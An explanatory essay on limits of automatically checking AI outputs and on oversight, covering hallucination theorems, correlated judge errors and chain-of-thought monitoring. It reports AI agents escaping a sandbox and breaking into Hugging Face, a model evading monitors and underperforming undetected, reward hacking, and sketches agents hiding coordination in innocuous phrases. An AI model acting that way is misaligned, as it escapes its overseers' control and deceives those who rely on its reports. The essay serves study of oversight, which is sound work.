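Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every numbered list of worlds if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector only has to check whether the model asserts any of them. If the machine broke down after three days, statement 4 will eventually arrive labelled false, and the detector will find it among the model's outputs. If the model makes no errors, the detector never reports one.

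Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with human feedback, in which people mark a model's bad answers. But the theorem assumes that the detector eventually receives every false statement with a correct label, and there may be infinitely many. The paper leaves open how many labels a reliable detector would need and what happens if some are wrong. It is also impossible to tell when the detector has finished, since the next label could reveal the model's first error.

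The negative result depends on the examples containing no denials. Ordinary language has negation, so the true statements in world 3 would include "the machine did not run for four days", which immediately shows that the model is wrong. If every false statement had a true denial among the examples, correct examples would provide the same information as labelled errors. Real text contains many denials, but people seldom deny something that nobody has claimed.

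The game also sets a stricter standard than most users need. A model counts as hallucinating even if it makes only one error in a trillion outputs, and the detector classifies the whole model instead of a single answer. A practical detector such as semantic entropy can be useful without meeting that standard.

### Can a program write correctly without being able to check?

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that writing true statements is easier than identifying the real world in this setting. For any numbered list of infinite worlds, a program that receives only true statements can eventually produce new true ones without making another mistake. In the example with multiples, a program that has received 12 can safely write 24, 36 and 48, because they are true whether the real world consists of multiples of 2, 3 or 12. But the program may leave out many true statements.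 If the world consists of the even numbers, a program that writes only multiples of 12 will never write 10 or 14.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends this work to programs that never stop making errors but make them at a limited rate. If *W*ₜ is the number of errors in the first *t* outputs, a program achieves the rate *β* if the long-run upper limit of *W*ₜ/*t* is at most *β*. A program that errs only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors but achieves a rate of zero, because its errors become steadily rarer, with only six in the first million steps.

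Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some collections of worlds, no program can guarantee that its errors will eventually stop, but a program can keep its long-run error rate at zero. For every rate above zero, there is also a collection for which that rate is the lowest any program can achieve. In the most extreme case, for any program, an opponent can choose a world and an order of examples so that the program never writes a true statement.

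Each of these collections has too many worlds to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. All possible programs can be put in such a list, so each collection must include worlds that no program can recognise. The results therefore have little bearing on ordinary facts. But they show a weakness in error rates. A program that repeats one correct statement nine times for each new error has an error rate of 10%, although most of its different statements may be wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also analyse programs that are not allowed to repeat themselves, and find a similar series of ever harder collections.

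### How errors in checking lead to errors in writing

The inequality that Kalai and colleagues proved applies to a finite set of responses instead of an endless game. They call the checking task "Is-It-Valid". With at most *v* valid responses and at least *e* wrong ones to any prompt,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in checking − *v*/*e* − *δ*

The checker's threshold is a probability of 1/*e*, and *δ* is the difference between the shares of the training text and of the model's own output that lie above it. Half of the checker's test is valid text taken from the training text, which the theorem assumes has no errors, and the other half is random errors.

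The proof treats the two kinds of checking error separately:

- **False acceptances:** If the checker accepts a wrong response to a prompt, the model writes that response with a probability above 1/*e*. The same response makes up at most 1/(2*e*) of the test for that prompt. So these responses appear at least twice as often in the model's writing as in the checker's mistakes.
- **False rejections:** Suppose the checker rejects a share *b* of the training text. This is half of the test, so the checking error is *b*/2. By the definition of *δ*, the model must give the rejected responses a total probability of at least *b* − *δ*. At most *v*/*e* of that can belong to valid responses, because there are at most *v* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*e*. The rest are errors.

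Adding the two parts gives the inequality. For example, suppose people ask a model about the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often, and the training text always gives the date. The model has learned 800 of the dates perfectly. The table compares two ways it could answer the other 200 questions.

| Reply about an unknown birthday | Error rate in checking | *δ* | Minimum error rate in writing | Actual error rate in writing |
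|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A random date** | 10% | 0% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| **"I don't know"** | 10% | 20% | None | 0% |

A random date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects every date for these 200 people, including the right ones. The right dates for 20% of the people make up 10% of the test, so the minimum is twice 10%, minus about 0.5% for *v*/*e*.

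The second model avoids errors by departing from its training text, which never contains "I don't know". That raises *δ* to 20% and removes the minimum error rate. Pretraining discourages a large *δ*, because if the model gives too much or too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions. Post-training can raise *δ*. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards.

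"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, provided the database was correct. The paper's inequality sets only a minimum for a model's error rate in writing, so a model whose probabilities perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones could still have a high one. The inequality also places no limit on a checker that uses outside information.

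Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a program can write correctly even when no program can check. Their program is allowed to keep to safe statements, while a pretrained model has to match the full range of its training text. This difference explains the apparent conflict between their result and this one.

Kalai and colleagues mostly leave nonsense out of their analysis. The inequality still holds if any nonsense the model writes counts as an error. But the checker's test then contains no nonsense, so the theorem doesn't show how well the model would recognise it.

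### Must every model make mistakes?

Xu and colleagues make a much broader claim, that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to every question, and the truth as a function that assigns each question one right answer. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

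The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, which includes each model at every stage of its training, and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the right answer to question *n* as one that none of the first *n* models gives. In the table, the answers are whole numbers, and the right answer is the smallest one that meets this condition.

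| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Model 2** | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Model 3** | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Right answer** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Model 3 gets the first two questions right, but it must fail on the third and every later one. Each model in the list therefore gets infinitely many questions wrong. If a program can list the models, a program can also compute the right answers. Xu and colleagues argue that this result covers all current models, because their running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.

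*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that give probabilities instead of a single answer. For each model, there is a question whose correct answer is defined to differ from the model's most probable answer.

The argument also works for checkers, with a small change. If every checker must either accept or reject, then whenever two disagree about an output, one of them is right, so the right verdict can't always differ from a whole group's. But the list can include each checker infinitely many times, and the right verdict on output *n* can be the opposite of the *n*th checker's. Every checker on the list then makes infinitely many mistakes. A checker that can also return "undecided" avoids mistakes on the outputs it declines to judge.

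This proof defines the right answers solely to contradict the models. It does not show that the truth about birthdays, medicines or train times has this form, or how often a model errs. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. This may be good advice, but it needs evidence about actual error rates.

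They also hold that the theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, because the model then learns about the truth from more than training examples. But if the outside knowledge is a fixed database, the model and the database together are still a program, and someone could use the diagonal argument to construct another truth that defeats the combination. The database still helps because it contains facts about the actual world.

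### Infinitely many errors, but a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the theorem by constructing a single truth for which every possible model gives infinitely many wrong answers. No program can compute this truth, since any program that did would be a model that makes no mistakes.

They object that users care about the probability of an error, not the number of questions that would cause one. Suppose the probability that a user asks question *i* is 1/2ⁱ, so that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, and so on. A model that gets every question after the thirtieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but a user has less than one chance in a billion of seeing one.

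Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. They assume that the training questions come independently from the same distribution as users' questions, and that all the training answers are acceptable. The proof uses a program that memorises the training examples and returns an empty reply to anything else. There are finitely many questions below any length, and very long questions are rare, so a large enough training set will almost certainly include nearly everything users are likely to ask.

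An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the guarantee for questions up to that length needs even more examples. No method can avoid exponential growth in every case. Suzuki and colleagues prove that if the number of examples is below a limit that also grows exponentially with question length, some truth and some distribution of questions will give an average error probability of at least one half. If the truth can be anything at all, a model cannot infer the other answers from those in its examples.

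Real language and facts have patterns, so models can succeed with far less data. Suzuki and colleagues use memorisation only to show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see in practice, which they attribute to the training data or the algorithm. Their reply succeeds on this point, but "negligible" describes what would happen with enough good data, not what a developer can achieve with the data that exists.

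### Which limits matter in practice?

The table sorts the results by how much they constrain someone who builds a checker today.

| Result | Practical effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **No program can judge every first-order formula** | Small | The checker can use a limited language or return "undecided" |
| **Some decidable problems take exponential time or more** | Moderate | Hard formulas can exceed any time limit, but many useful ones are easy |
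| **Correct examples may never reveal an error** | Moderate | Denials, labelled errors and outside sources all help, but none covers everything |
| **Errors in checking set a minimum for errors in writing** | Large for pretrained models, smaller if they can decline to answer | Many facts follow no pattern and appear rarely in the training text |
| **Every model errs on infinitely many questions** | Almost none | The truth is constructed to defeat the models, and the errors may be extremely rare |
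| **Some collections of worlds require endless errors** | Almost none | They include worlds that no program can recognise |

In practice, missing information limits automatic checking the most, and a faster computer cannot supply it. Faster computers and better solvers do let a checker decide more within a time limit.

Suzuki and colleagues prove a guarantee for questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. An attacker who can test a checker many times does not choose inputs at random. Worst cases matter more in this situation, because the attacker can search for an input that causes a rare failure and then submit it repeatedly.

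## How much do sense checks add to human oversight?

A checker's verdict matters only if it leads to an action, such as removing a page from a training set, lowering a score, blocking a reply or bringing an output to somebody's attention. The same error rates have different consequences for each action.

| Position | What a rejection does | Cost of false rejections | Cost of false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
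| **Filtering training data** | Removes text before a model learns from it | The model sees less poetry, fiction and unusual prose | The model learns from nonsense |
| **Scoring during training** | Lowers the reward for an output | The model learns to avoid sensible but unusual answers | The model learns to write nonsense that passes |
| **Gating outputs in use** | Blocks the output or makes the model try again | Users wait or get nothing | People and programs act on nonsense |
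| **Directing attention** | Sends the output to a person | The person wastes time | Nobody looks at the output |

OpenAI uses the last arrangement on a large scale to monitor its own models. Its monitors look for unauthorised actions instead of nonsense, but human attention is limited here too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning, and send likely serious violations to staff. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an unresolved alert counts as a rejection. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computation it monitors.

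Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results from OpenAI's new monitoring system. In September 2026, the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the system on records from July 2026, when its agents escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after that incident, so this is a weaker test than an unfamiliar attack would be. Neither article gives the number of false alarms, which largely determines how much work the system creates.

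### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% make no sense. A checker catches 90% of the senseless outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sensible ones.

- Of the 100 senseless outputs, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 sensible outputs, it flags 495.

The supervisor gets 585 flags, and only 90 of them (about 15%) are right. The checker still helps a great deal, because someone who read 585 outputs at random would find about six senseless ones. At two minutes each, the flagged outputs take 19.5 hours to read, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000.

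This assumes that the supervisor reads the last flag as carefully as the first. But the chance that the next ten flags are all false is nearly one in five, and someone who has just dismissed ten false alarms may not look closely at the eleventh flag. Reducing false alarms therefore matters more here than catching a few more senseless outputs. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of sensible outputs instead of 5%, the supervisor would get 189 flags, and nearly half would be correct. Catching 95% of senseless outputs instead of 90% would find only five more.

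### When checkers share blind spots

A developer would normally measure the 90% on a test set, perhaps one that people wrote. In use, the checker has to detect nonsense from a particular model. If the checker and the model were trained on similar text, the model will tend to make mistakes that the checker misses.

Suppose 60 of the 100 senseless outputs come from misconceptions that the checker shares, and it catches only 20% of those but still catches 90% of the other 40. It then finds 12 + 36 = 48 senseless outputs and misses 52 instead of 10. The number of flags falls only from 585 to 543, because most of them were false alarms, so the supervisor would have little reason to suspect that anything had changed.

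The value of a second checker depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, both checkers are assumed to have the original error rates.

| Arrangement | Flags | Correct flags | Senseless outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One checker** | 585 | 90 | 10 |
| **Two independent checkers, either can flag** | 1,064 | 99 | 1 |
| **Two independent checkers, both must flag** | 106 | 81 | 19 |
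| **Two checkers with identical errors** | 585 | 90 | 10 |

If two checkers make independent errors, the developer can combine them to get either far fewer misses or far fewer false alarms. A second checker that makes the same errors as the first adds expense without reducing either.

Language models fall somewhere in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some of this excess is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models had more closely matching errors, even when they came from different companies. This affects grading because a model that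 judges answers by its own knowledge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges grade 39 models. All nine gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

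The pattern also holds for newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies and measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*,

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so their ten votes carried about as much statistical information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although these models came from three different companies, their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Their majority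 vote was 93.3% accurate, hardly better than one of them alone.

Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making its majority vote more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had an effective size of 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three strong models. Effective size measures how much information the votes contain, which a simple majority doesn't necessarily use well.

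A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The study can't show why. Both kinds may read instructions too literally, for example, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. Shared "errors" can also include cases where the judges are right and the human label is wrong.

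Checks are probably most independent when they work by different means from the system they check. A parser or proof checker doesn't share a language model's misconceptions, although those misconceptions can return if a language model writes the formalisation. People also check differently from a model, which is one reason to have them review a random sample of accepted outputs as well as the flagged ones. In the example with shared misconceptions, 52 of the 9,457 accepted outputs make no sense, so a random sample of 500 would contain two or three, which is enough to reveal a problem but too few to estimate its rate accurately.

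### Does sense have to come first?

The proposal for a Tractarian filter, which would check the categories in everything a model writes, makes the much larger claim that sense checks are a prerequisite for all later safety work. Its reason is that an AI system that acts on meaningless text could do something absurd and irreversible before any other safeguard applied.

Sense checks do add something to human oversight, because a supervisor can't approve or forbid an action without knowing what it is. If an agent reports that it has "archived the Tuesday into the password", nobody can tell whether it has done something dangerous or nothing at all. A monitor that has to label the report safe or unsafe will still choose a label, but the label will be useless. Similarly, nobody can check whether an agent has obeyed an instruction that has no clear meaning.

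A dangerous plan usually makes sense. Whether "Copy the customer records to an outside server and delete the log" is harmful depends on who owns the records and whether they gave permission, and neither fact appears in the sentence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked together on the Hugging Face attack, which they could hardly have done with plans that made no sense.

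A model could still hide contradictions or secret goals in text that had passed the filter, although the proposal also claims otherwise. The rule about categories doesn't exclude contradictions, and two agents could agree that "the train leaves at nine" means "start copying", which would pass because every word is in the right category.

A command can be ambiguous even when its categories are correct. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recounts an 1864 case about a contract for cotton to arrive on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, each side claimed to have meant a different one, and the court held that it could not enforce the contract. An instruction to shut down "the backup server" is ambiguous in the same way if there are two.

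Some safeguards work without interpreting a model's outputs. A sandbox with no internet connection blocks requests to outside servers whether or not they make sense. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxing, monitoring and alignment training as layers that limit the damage if another layer fails, and cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. A sense check could be a useful extra layer. Of the existing layers, it would help monitoring most, because monitors read what models write.

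### Training a model to pass the check

If developers use the checker's verdicts as a score during training, the model changes in response to the check. Suppose 50% of a model's answers to some hard questions are right, 40% are obviously wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. The checker rejects only the obvious errors, and training continues until the model no longer makes them. The result depends on how many of those errors are replaced by right answers and how many by convincing errors.

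| | Right | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 50% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| **After, if the model learns the right answers** | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| **After, if the model learns to sound right** | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Every answer passes in both outcomes, so the pass rate can't show which one occurred. The checker has also become useless for oversight, since it now catches no errors, down from four out of five before training.

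People can also do the checking. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Training the model on human feedback made its answers more convincing but no more accurate, and the reviewers accepted more of the wrong ones. The models were far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest, but the time limit is still realistic for someone with 585 flags to read.

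More recently, researchers have tried to find out what a model has learned to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. While the coin stayed there, nobody could have found the fault by watching the program play. The paper's method gives a model contrasting beliefs to measure whether it is seeking reward.

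A detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons would solve much of this problem. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this idea mechanistic anomaly detection in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He writes that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he doesn't think anyone at ARC can explain how it would work.

A developer can keep one checker out of training and use it only for evaluation. If the pass rate rises on the training checker but not on the reserved one, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first without improving. This comparison requires the two checkers to miss different errors.

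### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which gives a supervisor something to check besides the answer. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to watch a more capable one for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o was much better at detecting reward hacking when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

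Whether this continues to work depends partly on whether the reasoning stays readable. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade chains of thought on two scales from 0 to 4:

- **Legibility:** whether a person could follow the reasoning.
- **Coverage:** whether it contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer.

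The legibility score is a sense check on reasoning. When Emmons and colleagues swapped words for nonsensical ones but kept the grammar, or put the text into code, legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored 97% to 100% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. The researchers graded only reasoning that had led to correct answers on hard problems, and the models had no incentive to hide anything. The researchers deliberately gave full marks for legibility to reasoning that was clear but mistaken.

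Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a more demanding test. They gave two much weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts. If the strong model skips steps that only it can fill in, the weak models will fail until they are given nearly all of the reasoning. Across 12 models and 84,396 chains of thought, a model's accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with how useful its reasoning was to the weak models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for usefulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was the third most accurate and ranked first for usefulness.

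GPT-OSS-120B had scored 97% for coverage in the earlier study. The two results are compatible, because a chain of thought can contain every step an educated person needs and still leave too much for a very small model to work out. If cheap, weak models do most of the monitoring, the small-model measure is more relevant.

OpenAI measured a different property, monitorability, in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's definition, which is how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Reasoning can make complete sense without containing any of this information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models.

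OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI says that most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A legibility check would not have found the decline, because the problem is what the reasoning leaves out.

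The design of future models could make their reasoning unreadable. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. The experts it cites feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor.

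Training could also remove the evidence. If a grader lowers the score whenever a chain of thought mentions cheating, a model can raise its score by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 therefore recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Monitors can still read it, as long as their verdicts don't become part of the reward. But a developer who keeps adjusting training until the monitors stop raising alarms is also, more slowly, selecting for models that the monitors don't catch.

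Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected two other models, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. The exposure makes reasoning that looks harmless weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that any of these models learned to conceal its reasoning.

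Outside assessors may be able to test such questions more independently. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, says that one of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards.

### What would a reasonable person do?

Courts have long judged conduct by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, so they don't need to list every mistake in advance. Rane argues that AI researchers should adopt this standard as an explicit goal. The average person doesn't always meet it and may, for example, occasionally text while driving.

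The standard works well for unstated requirements. In a 1917 case that Rane describes, the fashion designer Lady Duff-Gordon had given an agent named Wood the exclusive right to market her designs. She argued that the contract was worthless because he had never promised to market them. The judge held that the promise was implied, since the agreement would have made little sense without it. A list of rules would miss both this implied promise and the similar unstated requirement that a car wash needs a car.

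It also avoids the question of what a model intends. Courts usually ask how a reasonable person would have understood a speaker's words, whatever the speaker meant. Rane points to a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for false information from its chatbot, without having to decide whether the chatbot had meant anything.

Reasonable conduct requires more than making sense. In 1837 an English court considered a man who had built a haystack near his neighbour's property, ignored repeated warnings about fire and then put a chimney through it. His plan was easy to understand, which is how the neighbour knew it was dangerous. The haystack burned, and the court rejected the man's defence that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen it. A checker that applied the court's standard of reasonable conduct would be judging safety as well as sense, so a rejection alone would not show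 whether the output was unsafe or didn't make sense.

Courts have deliberately kept the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" vague. When a trial judge in Nevada told a jury that it meant about seven and a half on a scale of ten, the state's supreme court reversed the decision because the concept can't be expressed as a number. Courts can use a vague standard because they hear arguments from both sides. An automated checker needs a threshold, or some other way to reach a verdict thousands of times a day.

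One way to apply a vague standard is to let a language model interpret it. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a grading prompt that describes a reasonable person as someone who acts with ordinary prudence, follows the law, avoids negligence and considers other people's safety. The model must answer "reasonable", "neutral" or "unreasonable". This check is easy to apply and needs few resources, but a one-word answer gives a supervisor no reasoning to examine or dispute. Rane considers the chance to challenge a judgement essential to the reasonable person standard.

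There is some evidence that models' ideas of reasonableness resemble ordinary people's. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three published legal studies with language models in place of the human subjects, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Like the people in the original studies, the models gave more weight to social conformity than to costs and benefits when they judged negligence, although textbooks teach the opposite. This supports using models to estimate what a group of people would call reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether that group is right or whether it is the relevant one.

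Rane gives the example of an AI system that looks for poachers in aerial footage of African national parks. Farmers along the park borders often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory might mistake these farmers for poachers. Testing it with American raters would not reveal the problem, because they would probably make the same mistake.
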